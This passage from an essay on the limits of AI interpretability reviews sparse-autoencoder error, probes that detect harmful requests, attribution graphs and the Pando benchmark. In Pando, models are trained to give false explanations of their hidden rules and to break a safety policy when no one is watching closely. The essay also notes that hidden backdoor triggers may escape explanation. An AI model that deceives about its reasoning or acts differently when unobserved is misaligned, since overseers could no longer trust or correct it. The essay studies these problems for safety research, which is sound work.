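| Misses a blond person | 63% → 68% | 19% → 27% |

Compression increased missed blonds more among people not labelled male than among men, but the total number of errors rose by about a quarter in both groups. The increase differed more clearly by age. Errors rose by 36% for people not labelled young and 21% for the young, and among men they rose by 49% and 8% respectively. The networks already missed almost two thirds of blond men before any weights were deleted, and comparing a compressed network with the original can't reveal a failure that both share.

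All this is indirect evidence about explanations, because the researchers trained the compressed networks separately, not as descriptions of one particular model. But a score averaged over all inputs rewards both small models and small explanations for using their limited capacity on common cases.

### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

An SAE's reconstruction always leaves a remainder, the difference between the model's activations and the sum of the active features. This remainder would matter less if it consisted only of features that a large enough dictionary would include. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 to test whether it does.

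They first compared small and large SAEs. The larger ones had smaller errors overall, but did poorly on mostly the same tokens. They then split each SAE's error into a part that a linear formula could predict from the original activations and a part that it could not. If an SAE lacks a feature, that feature's direction is still present in the activations, so a linear formula should recover much of it. The unpredictable part is therefore less likely to consist of missing features.

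In the middle layers studied, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. In other layers it shrank somewhat. The unpredictable part fell when L0 rose. Limiting the number of active features may therefore leave a remainder that no dictionary can remove, though this extrapolates from today's dictionary sizes.

Other tests supported the distinction between the two parts. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about five points lower on interpretability. A better method for choosing which features are active reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. Both parts made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

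The size of the remainder is a poor guide to what it contains. Suppose a concept is active on 1 token in 100,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance in the activations on that token. Omitting it increases the average unexplained variance by only about 0.0001 percentage points. Engels and colleagues cite work by Adly Templeton and colleagues showing that whether an SAE learns a feature depends predictably on how often the concept occurs. A rare concept, such as a trigger for bad behaviour, would thus tend to be among the last that SAEs learn as their dictionaries grow.

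### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features keep the information a safety monitor needs. They compared two ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. One was a linear probe, a logistic regression on all of a model's activations, and the other used SAE features instead. The probes trained on activations did better. The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on SAEs because of this result and related work.

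The theorem on sparse hypotheses gave some reason to expect the opposite, because a detector that depends on a few features should be less easily disrupted when other features change. But the theorem assumes that the available features include the right ones. An SAE may have no feature for harmful intent, or its feature may be active on a slightly different set of prompts or have gaps caused by feature absorption.

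Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the comparison showed. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. If they don't, even an SAE that split activations perfectly into meaningful concepts might not help a detector generalise, and the result would be evidence against the hope that sparsity helps, not against SAEs. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that a complete and clean set of concepts should have done better, and that the large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right ones. He also stressed that the team had changed course because of several failures, not just this one.

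Both readings count against using L0 as a guide here. If Marks is right, a short list of concepts gives no advantage on new inputs even when the concepts are good. If Nanda is right, the lists omit or distort concepts that a plain probe can use.

More than one team has found this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about, even though newer SAE designs have improved it at a fixed sparsity.

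### Which signals survive

Deshpande's proof helps explain that warning. It shows that equal L0 and equal reconstruction error don't guarantee equal information, using two reconstructions of the same activations. Each damages a different one of two signals and leaves the other intact. Their errors and L0 are identical, so choosing between them requires knowing which signal matters.

Squared error also barely penalises leaving out faint signals. Suppose one direction in the activations has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. Dropping the faint direction adds a hundredth as much squared error as dropping the strong one, though a probe may be able to read the faint one fairly well. In a measure based on what probes can recover, with a regularisation constant of 1, the penalty for dropping the faint direction is about a quarter of the penalty for dropping the strong one.

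Deshpande trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an added penalty for changing what probes could recover. In three pairs of runs, the penalty reduced the distortion of probe predictions by about 11% at the same reconstruction error, with about 31 features active per token. Of the random targets tested, 67% to 69% became easier to recover, but 9% to 10% became harder. When GPT-2 had to name the person who receives something, it was 0.9 to 2.4 points less accurate with the new reconstructions than with the standard ones.

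In an experiment with artificial data, specifying in advance which signals to protect reduced their distortion by 25%, with no visible loss in reconstruction. This helps when researchers know what they want to monitor, such as harmful intent, but not when the danger is a hidden trigger, which they can't specify in advance.

### Attribution graphs and models with known hidden rules

An attribution graph traces how active features contribute to a model's output on a single prompt. Anthropic, which introduced the method for language models in 2025, said that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanisms at work. They include nodes for the reconstruction error, which contributes to the output in ways researchers can measure but not interpret, and they do not explain why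 attention heads attend where they do. If a behavior's trigger is absent from the prompt, the features that respond to it are inactive, so the graph omits them.

It is hard to know what an explanation of an ordinary language model has omitted, because nobody has the complete answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training 720 models to follow rules chosen in advance. Each model read ten facts, for example about a car for sale, and answered yes or no according to a hidden decision tree that used one to four of them. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, and others learned to give a false explanation that named irrelevant facts. In one of the three scenarios, the models decided whether to break a safety policy based on facts such as how closely anyone was watching.

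The test worked as follows:

1. A language model saw ten of the hidden-rule model's decisions, plus the output of one interpretability method on the same ten cases.
2. It wrote down its best guess at the rule.
3. A second language model applied that guess to 90 new cases, and the score was how often it matched the hidden-rule model.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
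|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradients estimate how much a small change to each fact would change the answer, and relevance patching refines the same idea. These methods helped by about three to six points. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit over seeing the ten decisions alone. Asking the model was the best option if its answers were truthful and slightly worse than nothing if they were not.

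Zhong and colleagues then examined what the methods' scores reflected. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in its score with relevance patching, but at most 2% with the SAE methods. The SAE features mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt. A list of active features could therefore be short and correctly labelled and still not show which of them affected the decision, which was the point of the test.

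The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, which came from a public collection trained on the original model, before it had learned any hidden rule. The scores also depend on how well a language model can use each method's output. But the setting was easy in most respects. The rules were small, the relevant facts were labelled, and the two answers were about equally common.

That balance is also why *Pando* provides little evidence about rare triggers. If a trigger appears in 1 case in 100,000, only about 1 in 10,000 random samples of ten cases would include it. Every method in the comparison ran on the same ten cases, so they would almost always have nothing to detect. To find such a rule, a method would have to examine parts of the model that are inactive on the available inputs, or search for inputs that activate them.

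### When a partial explanation is enough

Much of this evidence counts against explanations only if they have to be complete. Marks says that many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which would need a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. He thinks they have good reason to be disappointed. But he doubts that complete accounts are worth much more than approximate ones, and argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already.

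The strength of this reply depends on the question being asked about the model. Finding one way the bail model uses race is enough to show that it does. The explanation that included race had a fidelity of 98.9%, and nothing it left out could have made the model acceptable to the students. It is harder to show that a model does not use race, because any part the explanation omits might use it. Similarly, a partial explanation can reveal a hidden trigger, but if it reveals none, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

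Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what to look for but have no data that isolates it. One example is telling whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer its user would accept, when the two usually match. In one experiment, he and his colleagues used features to stop a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies from relying on gender, without any labelled data about gender. For that purpose, the explanation only had to cover gender.

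The example has two difficulties. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which Marks accepts as a reason to be less confident that the method will succeed on harder problems. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the situation would arise often, since people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put that effort into collecting the missing data instead.

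### Making omissions count

Another reply is to use a score that penalises an explanation for what it leaves out, as compact proofs do. Someone who knew only the lender's three rules could not prove that the model never approves an unqualified applicant, because the unexplained part of the model might approve one.

The protection depends on what the proof guarantees. A guarantee that the model is right about at least 99.9% of applicants can be true and tight even if the referral code still works. To rule out the code, the guarantee has to cover every possible application, including ones nobody has ever sent. Compact proofs don't yet work for large networks, so this protection is a reason to prefer one kind of score over another, but it can't yet be used to check a language model.

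Reviewing only the disagreements takes much less work. Hooker and colleagues suggest showing people the images on which compressed and original networks differ most, so that they can review a small set of difficult cases instead of labeling everything. The lender could likewise review the past applications on which the three rules disagree with the model, which would number about three in 300,000 on average. A clerk could read them in a few minutes and might notice that they contain the same code, even though a fidelity of 99.999% makes these cases look negligible.

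This works only for behaviour that already appears in the data. If no applicant has used the code yet, the explanation and the model agree on every application, so the clerk has no disagreements to review.
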